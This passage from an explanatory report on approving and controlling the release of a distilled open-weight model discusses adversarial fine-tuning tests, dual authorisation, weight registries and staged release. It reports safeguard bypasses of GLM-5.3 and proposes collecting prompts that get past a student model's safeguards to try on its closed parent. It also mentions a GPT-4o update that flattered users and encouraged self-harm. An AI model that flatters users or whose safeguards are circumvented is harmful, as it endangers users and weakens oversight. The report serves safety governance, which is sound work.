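Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. That error is on the side of caution, but several other shortcomings could have led them to underestimate the danger. Their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. All their tests used a near-final version of the model. That may be good enough for a research paper, but an approval should cover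 only the exact file that the testers attacked.

The zeros on the simulated networks are weaker evidence than they look. If a model fails all of *n* independent tasks, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all five tasks in a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is 45 per cent. If it fails all of 60 tasks, the limit is about 5 per cent. A test on five networks therefore can't rule out that the model could break into a good share of similar ones.

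OpenAI also built the model, designed the attack and judged the result, although SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests. There is no agreed standard for how strong the attack should be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

The student's testers can avoid one of these weaknesses. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival, but here the main comparison is with a single model, O, which anybody can already download. The testers can attack O and the student in the same way and compare the results. With invented scores on a test of some dangerous skill, it might look like this:

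| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| O | 22% | 41% |
| Student | 24% | 58% |

The student seems barely more dangerous than O before the attack but is 17 points ahead afterwards, which suggests that F's text made it much better at learning the skill. We would expect such a gap if distillation passes on general reasoning, as Anthropic claims.

The comparison with O is especially important for a small model. At F's prices, O cost $6 million to train and the student another $1 million. An attacker with a budget like the one OpenAI imagined could spend more than the developer spent on distillation. A high score for the student might mostly result from the attacker's spending, unless O scored much lower after the same attack.

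The testers should also check whether the student helps people attack F. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where monitoring makes such flaws harder to discover. A student that imitates F's answers may be useful for practising such attacks. To test this, the testers could collect prompts that get past the student's safeguards and try them on F.

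### Releases in 2026

Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, repeated part of OpenAI's approach for its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge of weapons and hacking. It found no new risk beyond existing open models. The training it describes removed refusals but did not try to make the models better at dangerous tasks, so this was a milder attack than OpenAI's. The company published no scores from these tests, but four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, each looking for different problems.

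Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a less reassuring example. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, because the model was so good at hacking. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, say selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings first. The weights appeared on 28 August.

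The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment on 17 September, nearly three weeks later. At the end of the month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and also note that the model can help defenders. By the time either assessment appeared, it was too late to withhold the weights. For the student, outside testers should report before the approvers decide.

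### Results that go out of date

A careful test can still become wrong when somebody finds a better way to train the model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from later training. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German trade report, gives these scores from Z.ai's documentation:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
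| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

A reviewer who judged the base model by GLM-5.2's score for exploiting flaws would have missed more than half of the ability that further training could bring out. The choice of test also matters, because further training raised the score for finding flaws much less.

OpenAI had found the opposite a year earlier, when extra training on hacking made little difference to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought this was because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent and because most of its failures were general ones, such as poor time management. The two cases involve different models and probably very different amounts of training. OpenAI's result covers only one method applied to one model in 2025, and later methods may do better.

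Allowing more attempts can also change a test result, even with no new method. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. They thought this might deter someone attacking a live system, where repeated failures attract attention, but could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same search would cost a tenth as much, even though the model file had not changed.

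Tse and colleagues therefore recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. This would cover fine-tuning the student or moving it from a hosted service to phones. A new attack technique wouldn't trigger a retest, because nothing about the student would have changed. The developer therefore also needs a deadline for repeating the attack with the best methods then available.

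### Two approvals

The team that wants to sell the student shouldn't approve its downgrade. It also shouldn't choose the tests, for the same reason that robust declassification keeps untrusted users from influencing a release.

The nearest established control is dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before the system will carry it out. Thiergart and colleagues take it from the government's security catalogue, which also suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair don't get used to covering for each other. For any operation on the weights, the SL5 draft also requires at least one of the two to be a weight custodian. Custodians belong to the highest of five staff tiers and undergo the most thorough vetting and monitoring.

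Software can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key. If each of the two approvers holds one part and the system needs both parts to sign a new label, neither approver can lower a label alone, and neither can a thief who steals one approver's credentials.

The catalogue's definition of dual authorisation doesn't require the approvers to be independent of the person asking. Two members of the student's team could satisfy it if both had the right clearance. A developer would have to add a rule that neither approver may belong to the team or earn a bonus from the product. For this request, one approver could be a custodian and the other a specialist in biological weapons who has read the test report.

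Each organisation decides which actions need two approvals, and the SL5 draft emphasises operations on covered models. The team could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the student is below the capability threshold, but that is what the approvers have to decide. The developer should therefore list "lowering any label" as an action that always needs two people.

The catalogue lists "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" among several ways to control flows between systems with different rules, but it doesn't explain how to build one. One possible design is a small program that is the only thing able to issue labels. It would

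1. compute an identifier from the student's file and compare it with the one in the test report
2. check that the report is recent enough and that both approvers have signed
3. issue a Low label for that file and no other
4. write the whole transaction to a log that the team can't edit.

This program would be a trusted downgrader, so it should be short enough for people to check thoroughly. It can confirm that the testers attacked the right file, but not that they attacked it hard enough. The catalogue provides for human review of cases that a program can't settle. The SL5 draft uses such reviews only for suspicious incoming data, but a developer could extend them to outgoing weights.

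The developer also has to enforce the label. The bandwidth limit that protects F won't stop a file as small as the student from leaving, so the equipment at the enclave's boundary would have to check labels and block any model file without a valid Low one.

### What a review is worth

A thorough review is expensive, so a developer should work out whether each one is worth doing. Let B be the benefit of a lower label, H the harm if a dangerous file gets through and C the cost of the review. If p is the chance that the file passes, and q the chance that it passes and is dangerous, the review pays for itself when

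pB − qH − C > 0

Take the same figures as before, $5 million in earnings and $1 billion for a mistake, and add a review that costs $2 million. If 80 per cent of such students pass, the result depends heavily on q:

| Chance of passing a dangerous student | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million |
| 0.2% | Nothing |
| 0.3% | Loss of $1 million |

Nobody can measure q this precisely, but the example suggests that a cheap, unreliable review can be worse than none. If a $200,000 review let a dangerous student through 1 per cent of the time, the expected loss would be $6.2 million, while keeping the student's High label would cost only the lost sales.

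The benefit and possible harm of a downgrade are usually much smaller when the files stay inside the company. Moving the student from F's enclave to the developer's ordinary internal network might save engineers some waiting and expose the model to a few hundred more employees, so a lighter test could justify the move. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend the most intensive testing for models beyond the closed frontier and simpler checks for those well below it.

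A developer can also save effort when testing related models. If it plans to train ten students of different sizes on the same dataset, testers could attack the largest one first. A good result would make the smaller ones less worrying, but a quick test of each would still be sensible because a smaller student might be better at one dangerous task.

### Keeping the label attached

Once both approvers have signed, the developer needs a record that people can find later. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes a central inventory, role-based access, and checks using hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file changes the code. A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a record and whether it has changed since.

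The student's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Hash of the 4-bit file |
| Starting weights | O, with its hash |
| Training data | Dataset written by F, with hashes of both |
| Label | Low, changed from High |
| Tests | Type of attack, computing used, date and results |
| Approvers | A weight custodian and a biology specialist |
| Scope | This file only |
| Next review | Six months after approval |

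A signed entry can still be wrong. If an engineer forgot to mention that F also graded the student's answers, the developer would sign an incomplete lineage, so the training system should record the inputs automatically. RAND's inventory covers models in production, so it might not yet include a student that a research team made last week. A label registry would have to include every checkpoint from the moment somebody saves it.

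The student's hash stays the same if an engineer renames the file or copies it to another folder, so a registry lookup still returns its label. Converting the file to another format or rounding its weights to fewer bits changes the hash, and the lookup then fails. A conversion program may also keep the weights but drop a label stored inside the file. The developer's systems should therefore treat any unknown model file as High until someone registers it, so that a forgotten label delays the engineer instead of causing a leak.

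No such default is possible outside the company. On the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a separate group, Unsloth, began offering compressed copies of 217 to 801 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. Each copy has a different hash from the original. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over when people upload modified versions to public platforms. A signed record can still help an honest user check where a file came from, but someone who wants to hide its origin can leave the record out.

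### Guessing a file's parents

When the record is missing, researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry by comparing weights. They can also look for a mark the developer added deliberately, either by altering the weights slightly so that copies remain recognisable after modification, or by training the model to produce a recognisable pattern in its text. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both weight comparisons and marks in the weights with some effort. They give no error rates, so a developer would have to measure them on its own checkpoints, whose history it knows.

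Even a fairly accurate method produces many false alarms when few files come from F. Suppose a developer finds 10,000 unlabelled checkpoints on old servers, and 100 of them derive from F. A method that detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from F | 90 | 10 |
| Not derived from F | 198 | 9,702 |

Fewer than a third of the flagged files would come from F, and the test would miss ten that did. That is accurate enough to decide which files to examine first, but not to give the other 9,712 a Low label.

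Comparing weights wouldn't show that the student was distilled from F. The student's weights started as O's, so an accurate method would name O, which is Low, as the parent. Only the student's outputs could link it to F, but similar outputs might also mean that both models had learned from similar text. Inferring a distilled model's ancestry is therefore a poor substitute for recording it.

### Taking it back

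The developer can raise the student's label again at any time. It should then also raise the labels of everything made from the student, including any fine-tunes engineers produced in the meantime. It could find these using the registry's lineage records.

Raising a label does nothing about copies that other people hold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", and Casper and colleagues make the same point by comparing two cases at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

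A staged downgrade postpones the irreversible step. Thinking Machines proposes starting with limited access through a monitored service, then opening the service more widely, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. For the student, the stages could be:

| Stage | Who holds the weights | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal network | The developer | Yes, unless someone has stolen a copy |
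| Hosted service for selected customers | The developer | Yes, but customers keep the answers they collected |
| Hosted service with fine-tuning | The developer | Yes, with the same exception |
| Customers' phones | Anyone who copies the file | No |

Fine-tuning through a hosted service is the most informative stage before release. Customers can train the student on their own data, which reveals more of its capabilities than prompting alone, while the developer watches for misuse and can cut off access. A few months without detected misuse would be only modest evidence of safety, because people planning something dangerous have good reason to wait until they can use the weights unobserved.

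Thinking Machines says it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process. The student's approvers would need to settle this before seeing the results, because otherwise the team would probably press for a figure that the student could meet. They might require, for instance, that the student stay within 5 points of O after the strongest attack available.

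An expiry date is a simpler safeguard. If nobody repeated the tests within six months, the Low label could lapse and the student would go back to the enclave. This takes little effort, and repeating the tests can catch improvements in attackers' methods, which a staged process may miss once the file has reached its last stage. But an expiry date only works while the developer controls every copy. If the student was on phones, the developer could stop distributing it and remove it from the next version of the app, but anyone who had already copied the file could keep using it.

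The two safeguards work well together if the approval expires. Suppose the approvers clear the student model for use on phones in January, but the team isn't ready to ship until October. Under a 90-day limit, the team would have to request approval again, and the testers would attack the model with the methods available in October while it was still on the developer's servers.
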